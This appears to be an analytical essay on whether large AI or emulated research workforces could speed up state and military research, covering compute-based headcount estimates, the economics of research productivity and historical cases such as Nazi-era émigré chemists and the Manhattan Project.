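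Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked how an employer could get the most from emulations that did not mind being deleted. The employer would save an emulation when it was rested and working at its best, start a new copy from that saved state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thought this might raise productivity several-fold on tasks that take less than an hour. An employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best result and repeat the process.

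Saved copies could also solve Dai's problem of loyalty. A state could test one saved version exhaustively, then run any number of copies that all began with the same loyalties, and delete them before experience changed those loyalties. Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He suggested that such a group could staff an ideologically uniform army, bureaucracy and police force.

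This method suits research less well than police work. Frequent deletion would keep the workforce loyal but erase what it had learned. A scientist who has spent two years on a problem knows things that the copy from two years ago does not, so the state would have to save the experienced version and test its loyalty again. Shulman's argument also leaves aside whether emulations have experiences. If they do, the method kills them in enormous numbers.

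Shulman expected countries to come under pressure to allow these practices. If economies could double in weeks, a country that used superorganisms could gain economic and military dominance over countries that banned them. It might also accept a war in which retaliation destroyed 90 per cent of its population, because it could replace the dead with copies. It could do this only if its computers, power stations and chip factories survived, and any ordinary human citizens would still have reason to object. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats the paper as another argument that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world, a claim he had debated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

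### From computing power to head count

The number of software researchers a state can run at once follows from a simple division:

copies = available computing power ÷ computing power one copy needs

A copy that works ten times as fast needs roughly ten times the computing power, so with a fixed supply of computing power the state can run only a tenth as many. The number of copies multiplied by their speed stays about the same.

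The forum post estimates that running one brain emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips. If we take 20,000 as the central figure and 18 million H100-equivalents as the world's stock at the end of 2025, all the world's AI computing power could run 900 emulations. Dai's first 10 billion von Neumanns, each at ten times human speed, would need about 100 million times that stock.

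The same chips can supply far more workers if they run AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which AI systems reason and write. In tests on AI research problems, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one day's work for a human researcher. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, five times the number of human researchers in China and the United States combined.

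| Tokens a day | Tokens per researcher-day | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| 10^13 | 500,000 | 20 million |
| 10^13 | 5 million | 2 million |
| 10^12 | 5 million | 200,000 |

The first three rows cover the paper's range of uncertainty. The paper assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power per token than today's systems. In the last row, the system also needs ten times as much, so the same chips produce only 10^12 tokens. Two tenfold changes reduce 20 million researchers to 200,000, twice the number of Dai's clones.

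The figure of 500,000 is also weaker than it looks, because it measures how much the models wrote in the time allowed. A model that worked for eight hours and failed would count the same as one that finished the task.

The 20 million figure counts researcher-days of work completed each day, so it already combines the number of systems and their speed. If each AI system generated 50 tokens a second around the clock, it would produce about 4.3 million tokens a day, the work of 8.6 researchers, and OpenAI's computers could run 2.3 million such systems at once. If each generated 500 tokens a second, the computers could run only 230,000, but each would do the work of 86 researchers.

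The head count can also grow without new chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better software cuts the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science about threefold each year. This estimate rests on a small set of models over a short period, and combining it with three less direct estimates gives a fall of about 2.5-fold. The forum post projects that the world's stock of AI chips will rise from 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million a year later. Together, these trends would let the world run six or seven times as many copies of an equally capable system after a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 25 times.

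A state may prefer better researchers to more of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a state could use additional computing power for smarter models or to let each model think for longer. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose experiments, tested longer thinking with Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic. A version set up to think for longer used the computing power for its experiments 1.38 times as efficiently and cost 53 per cent more to run. The uncertainty range was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency.

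### Computing power in the United States and China

In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues roughly estimated that the United States had more than five million chips dedicated to AI, but they gave no figure for China. Epoch AI, which researches computing trends, found in a 2025 survey that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's total, and secret or undeclared machines could change the shares.

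If those shares hold more widely, the United States could run five times as many copies of the same AI system as China. This lead is large but smaller than the uncertainty in the number of tokens a researcher needs. Better software could also offset it. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a country with one-fifth of the chips could run as many copies as the leader if its software were about a year and a half ahead. The leader would also have fewer copies for military research if most of its chips were serving commercial customers.

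### Why an agent is not yet a researcher

In September 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 AI agents running at the same time. An agent is an AI system that uses other software to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. These agents were not equivalent to 30,000 additional researchers, because one agent may be running a two-minute test, another may be waiting for a program to finish, and a hundred may be trying the same repair. A researcher also decides which question is worth asking, recognises when a result is probably wrong and applies lessons from one project to the next. AI systems do these things less reliably than they carry out well-defined tasks.

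The volume of output is a poor guide for the same reason. Pruet and colleagues calculate that American AI chips could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written, yet they say this output has not qualitatively changed the foundations of national power. They suggest that the models may not be capable enough, or that people may not have learned how to use them. Factory owners similarly missed much of what electricity could do at first, because they used electric motors as a direct substitute for a central steam engine. If the second explanation is right, national power could change without any further improvement in the models.

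Generous and colleagues point out that a government cannot predict from theory what 100,000 agents on a supercomputer would discover, and conclude that the only way to find out is to try it at scale. Their advice is reasonable for problems with cheap tests, but they worked with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that would be a natural place to spend money on such an experiment.

### Measuring what a state could use

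Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that would help governments compare their positions. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens, or some other useful output, at a given quality. "Inference" means running a trained model. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that capacity becoming available.

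The time a state needs to redirect computers matters because most AI chips belong to companies. Suppose one country can produce 100 trillion tokens a day but needs 60 days to redirect its computers, while another can produce 30 trillion a day and needs five days. In a month-long crisis, the first country would get no tokens from the redirected computers and the second would get 750 trillion. The first would not catch up until about day 84. A large lead in computing power would therefore help in a decade of weapons research but could be useless in a sudden confrontation.

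Both measures would be hard to calculate. A government would need an agreed test of quality, since a million tokens from a weak model may be worth less than a thousand from a strong one. It would also have to decide whether to count chips that its companies own abroad. Mobilisation could be slow for reasons other than hardware, such as contracts, legal authority and the need to move models onto secure networks. Generous and colleagues believe that China's AI companies already work closely with its armed forces, while American defence agencies have little access to the most powerful models for many important tasks. If they are right, China may have the shorter latency, but they give no figures for either country.

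## How much discovery more and better researchers produce

A hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries less than a hundred times as fast, because some would repeat each other's work, they would use up the easier discoveries sooner, and they would have to wait for laboratories. Economists use a standard equation to account for duplication and the exhaustion of easy discoveries, and a separate formula for shortages of equipment and experiments.

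### The research equation

The equation relates the growth of knowledge to the labour that goes into research:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of knowledge. Economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. S is effective research labour. θ is a constant that sets the units and accounts for factors the equation leaves out, such as the quality of universities.

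The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much research speed rises with labour. Doubling the labour doubles the speed when λ is 1 and raises it by less when λ is below 1.

The exhaustion exponent, β, measures how quickly each further 1 per cent gain in knowledge becomes harder as knowledge grows. At β = 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep knowledge growing by the same percentage for ever. At β = 3, every doubling of knowledge makes the next 1 per cent eight times as hard to find (2³ = 8), so a country has to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace. If λ is 1, it needs 3 per cent more researchers every year to keep knowledge growing by 1 per cent a year.

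### Estimates from American research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much harder progress has become in the United States. They divided the growth of total factor productivity in each decade since the 1930s by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing national spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives roughly the number of skilled workers the money could have hired.

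In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3 per cent a year. Productivity growth fell by almost half over the same period, so growth per researcher fell 41-fold, or 5.1 per cent a year.

If λ is 1, β is the yearly fall in growth per researcher divided by the yearly growth of knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses these estimates and puts β at 3.1, which implies that knowledge grew by about 1.6 per cent a year. If λ is 0.75, duplication explains part of the fall in growth per researcher, and the estimate of β drops to 2.4.

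Bloom and colleagues also looked at narrower fields, because some economists had argued that national totals were misleading. As an economy invents new kinds of product, these economists reasoned, it spreads its researchers over more of them, and research on each one might be as productive as ever. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s, a fall in research productivity of 6.8 per cent a year. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the companies they examined.

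The data have weaknesses. The spending total includes music, books and films, and it leaves out foreign research that Americans used. A post on the blog Nintil points out that the chip result depends on which companies one counts, and that including Intel makes the fall much steeper. Intel may simply have got worse at research, but that cannot explain a similar fall in crops and medicine, and the post accepts that physicists have used up many of their easier discoveries.

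*Should-Read*, a short online comment from Equitable Growth, raises a more basic objection by asking why percentage growth should be the benchmark for progress. A plant breeder who adds two bushels an acre every year achieves a smaller percentage gain each time. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Neither percentages nor fixed amounts measure military progress well, because it often depends on reaching a threshold, such as whether a sensor can detect a submarine at a useful range.

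For a state planning a very large workforce, λ is more important than β, but the evidence on it is thinner. Bloom and colleagues assumed the figure of 0.75, and MacAskill and Moorhouse adopted it. In historical data, research labour and knowledge rose together, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from duplication and how much from exhaustion. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by the economists Jones and Williams as some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

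### Duplication and coordination

If a state multiplies its research labour by 100, research goes about 3 times as fast at λ = 0.25, 10 times as fast at λ = 0.5 (100^0.5 = 10), and about 32 times as fast at λ = 0.75.

The equation may also be wrong for very large increases. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with an alternative in which speed rises with the logarithm of labour, so each tenfold increase in labour adds the same amount of speed. They set it to match λ = 0.75 for small changes. The table extends their calculation to several sizes of workforce and leaves out exhaustion.

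| Labour multiplied by | Speed at λ = 0.25 | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.75 | Speed if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| 10 million | 56 | 3,200 | 180,000 | 13 |

The last two columns match for small changes, but at ten million times the labour they differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Bloom and colleagues' data cover a 23-fold rise over about eighty years, so they cannot show which column is right for a sudden millionfold increase.

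Duplication is one reason λ falls below 1. Another is that larger teams spend more of their time coordinating. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Splitting them into groups reduces the talking, but someone then has to divide the problem and fit the results together, and few people understand the whole of a large project.

Organisations usually protect their directors' time by sending them only the problems that nobody below them could solve. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, in *Transformative AI and Firms*: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." If a state adds 100,000 researchers under the same few directors, those directors will receive more of these problems than they can handle. The added researchers could direct some projects themselves if they were as able as von Neumann, but they would still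 have to agree on who was in charge.

Some work also has to be done in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, no number of extra people can make it more than ten times as fast. Faster researchers get through those steps sooner, so λ is probably closer to 1 for an increase in working speed than for an increase in numbers. But working faster doesn't shorten a chemical reaction or a two-year drug trial.

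Specialisation makes teams larger. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes a "burden of knowledge", in which one person can master a shrinking share of science as it accumulates. A problem that crosses several fields then needs several specialists, who have to explain their work to each other. An AI system that knew all the fields would avoid much of this, while a human clone would have to specialise like anyone else.

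The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so average ability falls as the profession grows. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the economists Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent duplication effect to this decline. Effective research labour already allows for ability, so including the decline in λ would count it twice. If the decline accounts for half of λ's shortfall from 1, correcting for it raises an estimate of 0.75 to 0.875, and 100 times the labour gives 56 times the speed instead of 32.

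A state can also concentrate its researchers in one field. Suppose 100,000 clones each do the work of ten ordinary researchers. Added to the 1.6 million researchers in the United States, they would raise total labour by about 60 per cent and, at λ = 0.75, total research speed by about 44 per cent. If they all joined a single field with 1,000 ordinary researchers, they would multiply its labour by about 1,000 and its speed by almost 180. The state could therefore speed up one weapon-related field far more than science as a whole, at least until that field's easy discoveries ran out.

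### How a fast start slows down

Suppose knowledge in a field grows by 1 per cent a year and β is 3. A state adds enough researchers to make the work ten times as fast, then holds their number constant for ten years. If A starts at 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Growth starts at 10 per cent a year.
2. At β = 3, a constant workforce adds the same amount to A³ every year. Here it adds 3 × 0.10, or 0.3.
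3. After ten years, A³ is 1 + 10 × 0.3, or 4. A is therefore 1.59, a rise of 59 per cent.
4. Because A³ has quadrupled, further progress is four times as hard, and growth has fallen to 2.5 per cent a year.

The number of baseline-years the state has gained depends on what would have happened without the programme. If the original workforce had stayed the same size, it would have added only 0.03 to A³ each year and taken 100 years to reach 4. Annual growth in knowledge would have fallen to 0.25 per cent by the end. But countries have generally kept growth steady by hiring more researchers. At a steady 1 per cent a year, knowledge takes 46 years to rise by 59 per cent, so by that measure the programme produced 46 baseline-years in a decade.

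A state should use the lower number when its rivals are still hiring, which they normally are. Pruet and colleagues imagine undersea sensing advancing ten times as fast throughout the 2030s, which would require research effort to keep growing after its initial rise.

The size of the reduction depends on how fast research productivity has been falling, which is β multiplied by the historical growth rate. In the example it falls by 3 per cent a year. At the 5 per cent that Bloom and colleagues found for crops, ten years of tenfold effort would produce about 36 years of progress at the old pace. At the 6.8 per cent they found for computer chips, it would produce about 30. The gain is smaller for chips, despite the rapid growth in their density, because the industry sustained that growth by adding researchers every year. A sudden tenfold increase partly replaces hiring that would have happened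 anyway.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They define a century of progress as a hundred years at the steady pace of the past, with the number of researchers growing by 4 per cent a year and knowledge by 1.25 per cent. This would multiply knowledge by about 3.5. They use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4.

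In one scenario they describe, research labour jumps 21.5-fold at the start, which makes research ten times as fast. It then grows by 40 per cent a year to maintain progress as discoveries become harder to find, and after ten years it is about 620 times its original level. Without the initial jump, they say, labour would have to roughly double every year, growing about 1,000-fold in total.

Solving their equation for continuous growth gives a somewhat higher requirement. Doubling labour every year for ten years produces about 81 years of progress, and a century of progress in the same period requires a 2,700-fold rise in labour. If all the new researchers arrived at the start, a state would need about 250 times the original labour throughout the decade to make a century of progress.

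There are about ten million researchers in the world, so 250 times the original labour equals 2.5 billion ordinary researchers. Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses working at ten times human speed would supply that if each genius, before counting the speedup, could do the work of five ordinary researchers. The estimated 20 million AI researchers on OpenAI's computers are less than a hundredth of that number, and Dai's 100,000 clones would each have to do the work of 25,000 ordinary researchers.

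MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the required growth because AI systems are multiplying quickly. In their conservative case, AI research effort matches the human total and then grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten million-fold. The case assumes that companies can no longer increase the computing power they use for training, and it excludes any feedback loop in which AI improves AI. They calculate that this growth would produce more than 300 years of progress. The continuous version gives about 280, so the conclusion still stands by a wide margin if the equation holds at that scale.

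The logarithmic alternative removes most of the margin. A ten-million-fold increase would then raise the growth rate only 13-fold, before any allowance for exhaustion. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is no longer clear under this version. They also allow for slow experiments by assuming the world would need ten times as much cognitive labour as their main calculation suggests. That assumption makes sense only if more thinking can make up for missing experiments.

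### When experiments are the limit

A simple formula shows what happens when it cannot. Let L be research labour and E the number of experiments, both starting at 1 and equally important:

output = [½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/E). If the state has 100 times the labour but no more experiments, output is 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98. With unlimited labour the first term vanishes and output reaches 2. The table gives the results for other values, always with experiments fixed.

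| Labour multiplied by | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.67 | Output at σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 16 |

At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and 100 times the labour gives 10 times the output. The value of a huge workforce therefore depends on σ, which researchers would have to measure quite precisely, since the ceiling is twice the original output at σ = 0.5 and 16 times at σ = 0.8.

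The best available evidence supports a low value of σ. Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The result for the median field corresponds to σ of about 0.5. But the study compared teams of different people and did not vary the balance between people and equipment, so it is only indirect evidence about how far researchers could replace experiments.

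Jones also gives examples in which one task sped up far more than the field it serves. A computer takes a minute to invert a table of numbers that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to match what it produced in one. Jones argues that drug development has not sped up to match because finding a protein's shape is only one step in a long process.

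In Jones's own model a laboratory can reallocate its budget, which raises the ceilings. About a third of research spending goes on things other than people. If machines became infinitely good at every task that this third pays for, the laboratory would spend its whole budget on people, and at σ = 0.5 progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they became that good at only half of those tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

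The same reasoning applies in reverse to a state whose researchers are unlimited and cost nothing. It could spend all the salary money on equipment and experiments, tripling that part of the budget, and research would go 9 times as fast. If it could not get more equipment at any price, research would go 3 times as fast. A rich state could also increase the budget, but particle accelerators and test ranges take time to build, and new weapons also need factories.

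AI systems can raise the limit further by taking over work that now needs people, such as running experiments through laboratory robots. Jones calculates that infinitely capable AI would speed up research by a factor of at most 4 if it could do a quarter of researchers' current tasks, and at most 225 if it could do 90 per cent. For a tenfold gain, it would have to do slightly more than half of them. He concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

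MacAskill and Moorhouse have several answers to the problem of experiments. Abundant researchers could design each experiment far more carefully and get more out of existing data. There would be strong economic reasons to build more laboratories and move people into them. Theory can sometimes advance far with little data, as when Einstein developed general relativity. And technological progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in medicine.

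Jones disagrees about the average. He argues that an economy needs many kinds of technology together, so the areas that improve slowly hold it back more than the fast ones pull it forward. Weapons fit his description better, since a missile with perfect guidance software still needs an engine, which a century of progress in mathematics won't supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about better experiments is stronger, because a state could use such experiments directly in the slow fields. How much this would help is unknown, and studies of countries that suddenly gained or lost scientists provide little evidence, because those scientists usually needed laboratories too.

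### Where exceptional ability matters most

The research equation counts one researcher with the ability of ten as equal to ten ordinary researchers. Amodei proposed a more useful way to think about ability in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that we should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Chatterji and colleagues list several things that can limit these returns, including the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of the problem, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics.

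*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models mathematically where a manager should use people of exceptional ability. In the model, ordinary or "routine" workers extend what is already known, and geniuses can work out an answer from first principles. This idea of genius comes from a story about von Neumann, who was asked how far a fly travels if it flies back and forth at 15 miles an hour between two cyclists who start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each. The easy solution is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. Von Neumann answered at once and said he had added up the infinite series of ever shorter trips.

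Questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and only the answer at the midpoint is known. The further a question is from the midpoint, the less the known answer reveals about it. If d is the distance, the two kinds of worker produce the following value:

- routine worker: 1 − d/q, falling to zero at distance q, beyond which a guess is worse than no answer
- genius: 1 − ηd², where η is the difficulty of creating new knowledge

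The table uses q = 0.25 and η = 2.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Genius | Gain from using a genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.995 | 0.195 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A genius adds little on an easy question because a routine worker can answer it nearly as well. A genius also adds less on the most distant questions, which are hard even for a genius. The gain is greatest at a distance of 0.25, where routine workers first become unable to contribute. A manager with few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions at the edge of what routine workers can do, and move to more distant questions only as more geniuses become available. The best distance can be slightly inside that edge if routine workers can handle fairly distant questions and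 genius work gets harder quickly with distance. With q = 0.4 and η = 4, for example, it is 0.31.

In the model, a genius can be equated to a number of routine workers only when the distance is small enough. At a distance of 0.10, a genius is worth about 1.6 routine workers. At 0.30, a million routine workers produce nothing, while a single genius produces 0.82.

Agrawal and colleagues then suppose that AI geniuses are available in unlimited numbers but find new knowledge somewhat harder to create than human geniuses do. At first, managers leave routine workers where they are, give AI the moderately hard questions and move human geniuses to the hardest ones, where their advantage is largest. When managers later reconsider the routine work, AI replaces all the routine workers if its difficulty parameter is no more than 1/q². This limit is 16 in the example, so AI's difficulty parameter could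 be eight times that of a human genius and AI would still replace all the routine workers.

A serious gap for a state interested in research is that the model discards the knowledge a genius creates after it answers one question. In real science, ordinary researchers can build on a discovery, so the model might understate how useful a few geniuses are on questions far from existing knowledge. The model also treats every question as equally valuable and assumes that the manager knows how hard each one is. A research director usually doesn't know in advance whether a problem needs a genius, because finding out is part of the research.

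Jones's results imply another limit on the value of genius. If a project has ten necessary steps and genius helps with one, the other nine soon determine how fast the project goes. Exceptional researchers are most valuable when the step holding up a project is one that ordinary specialists cannot do at all.

### Fields that need few experiments

Extra researchers, especially exceptional ones, should make the most difference in fields where most of the work is thinking. Jones gives pure mathematics and software design as examples, and MacAskill and Moorhouse add theoretical economics and computational biology. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and software can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language. The most similar military tasks are code-breaking, finding flaws in an enemy's software, and extracting more information from signals that sensors already collect.

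In another group of fields, simulation could replace some of the physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include materials science, robotics, synthetic biology and the study of how drugs move through the body. A simulation helps only as far as scientists already understand what they are simulating, so engineers would still have to test whether a new alloy that does well in simulation survives the heat and vibration of an engine.

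Particle physics and drug development are the usual examples of fields where experiments dominate. Experiments also dominate much weapons research, because engineers have to test engines, explosives and undersea sensors in conditions they can't fully model. A state that gained a million exceptional researchers but no new test ranges might therefore break a rival's codes years before it could find that rival's submarines.

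## What history shows about gaining, losing and massing scientists

States that have multiplied their scientists a hundredfold have taken decades to do it, so no case shows what a sudden increase of that size would achieve. But several states have suddenly gained or lost some of their best scientists for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going. Economists treat these events as natural experiments and compare the affected fields or departments with similar ones that were unaffected. Their results mostly concern the value of exceptional individuals. The main evidence on the value of having many scientists comes from the American research effort in the Second World War and the long Soviet attempt to outdo the United States in scientific manpower.

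### Refugees from Nazi Germany

In April 1933, two months after taking power, Germany's Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, who included university professors. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) measured what the United States gained from the chemists who emigrated there. It studied chemists because they patent a great deal, whereas the more famous refugees, physicists such as Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, did much of their work in secret and seldom patented it.

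In their 2013 draft, Moser and colleagues began with all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. These émigrés held patents in 60 classes of the American patent system. The comparison group was 106 classes with patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés. The table counts only patents by American inventors, so it excludes the émigrés' own.

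| Patents per class per year | Before 1933 | From 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Émigré fields | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Comparison fields | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

Émigré fields therefore gained about 108 more patents a year than the others. The gap falls to 75 after adjusting for the age of each field, foreign patenting and agreements between firms to share patents. Moser and colleagues report this as a 31 per cent increase, relative to the average in the comparison fields. Relative to the émigré fields' own average before 1933, it would be 50 per cent.

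The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. To test for this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to think about American prospects. The estimate rose to 71 per cent. One possible explanation is that antisemitism kept refugees out of the most promising work. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish.

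The result is less secure when the analysis allows each field its own pre-1933 trend. The estimates for individual years stay about the same size, but many are no longer distinguishable from zero. The total is also suspiciously large. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes makes 4,500, or more than 170 a year for each of the 26 chemists. Some of this is double counting, because one patent can belong to several classes. Moser and colleagues also found younger refugee chemists working in the same fields as the professors, so the increase probably reflects the movement of many more people than those 26.

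Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields, and established inventors did not become more productive. The increase was also slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s. A state that recruits great scientists partly for the people they will attract may wait twenty years for the full benefit.

New arrivals can also crowd out the people already there. Moser and colleagues describe a study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in their fields began to emigrate. This may be because the two groups were competing for a fixed amount of journal space and other resources.

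### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The dismissals also damaged the German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many of their buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how these two losses affected output across departments that suffered them to different degrees. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed down in the long run. The same percentage loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

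Waldinger, in earlier work that Moser and colleagues summarise, attributes the lasting decline to weaker appointments in later years. Losing brilliant colleagues did not make the scientists who remained less productive. Much of a great scientist's value to a department may therefore lie in helping it hire other strong scientists later.

The comparison favours people because a government can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, but Nazi Germany could not invite back the professors it had expelled. This difference has little to do with research. The equipment of the 1930s was also cheap by modern standards. Borrowed rooms are enough for a department of theoretical physics, but not for one that depends on a particle accelerator.

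More recent evidence from Ukraine nevertheless supports the same conclusion. According to *War and Science in Ukraine*, the war has physically damaged 22 per cent of the country's top universities, but the loss of scientists is the main cause of the fall in research output.

### When a star scientist dies

Deaths provide a cleaner test than dismissals, because they remove one scientist at a time and leave the country's institutions intact. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. It compared each star's co-authors with similar co-authors of stars who had not died. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

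Co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most output. Those whose star had been well connected to the main funding agency lost no more than others, which suggests that the star's ideas had mattered more to co-authors than the star's influence. Stars had 47 co-authors on average, so the co-authors' combined loss was roughly the output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

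That is a substantial loss from one death, but it is tiny compared with the 25,000 ordinary researchers each of Dai's clones would have to match to produce a century of progress in a decade. However, the stars in this study came from roughly the top 5 per cent of their profession, and someone as rare as von Neumann may be worth far more to his colleagues.

The death of a star scientist can also help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared 3,076 small subfields in which 452 stars had worked before dying between 1975 and 2003 with 31,142 matched subfields whose stars had lived. Publications by the dead star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the total rose by 5.2 per cent, though that estimate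 is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The new papers mostly came from people outside the subfield, drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep them out. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's closest collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication.

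Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the result outside the life sciences, since teams are much smaller in pure mathematics and much larger in particle physics. If something similar does happen in other fields, it is a problem for a workforce copied from one person. Thousands of von Neumanns who agreed about which approaches were promising might discourage everyone else from trying the others, and unlike ordinary leaders of a field, they would not retire or die at different times.

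### Talent that never reaches research

A state may already have, or be able to recruit, exceptional people who do little research. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. Higher scorers later did more mathematical research. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from top-ten programmes. The Olympiad medals do not seem to have caused this success, because contestants who narrowly missed one later did about as well as those who narrowly won one.

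Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34 per cent fewer publications, and received 56 per cent fewer citations, than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Closing that gap would raise their publications by about half and more than double their citations. The real loss may be larger, because a teenager from a poor country has probably had less coaching and the same score could therefore indicate greater ability. But some of these contestants may have done valuable work in engineering, business or government, which would not appear in a count of mathematics papers.

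This makes recruiting young talent look more promising than hiring scientists who are already doing important research. A government that pays for a brilliant 18-year-old's education may gain a mathematician the world would otherwise not have had. But each country sends no more than six contestants a year, so there is no large untapped supply of them.

### The Manhattan Project

The best-known case of massing scientists for war is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Chemists in Germany had discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms could be split. The US Army took charge of the American work in the summer of 1942, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor that December, and the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 to design the bombs. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, just under three years after the Army took over.

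The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Hewlett and Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962). That is roughly $30 billion at 2022 prices.

| Use of the money | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly plants to enrich uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, to make plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, to design the bombs | 74 | 4% |
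| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Administration and heavy water | 64 | 3% |

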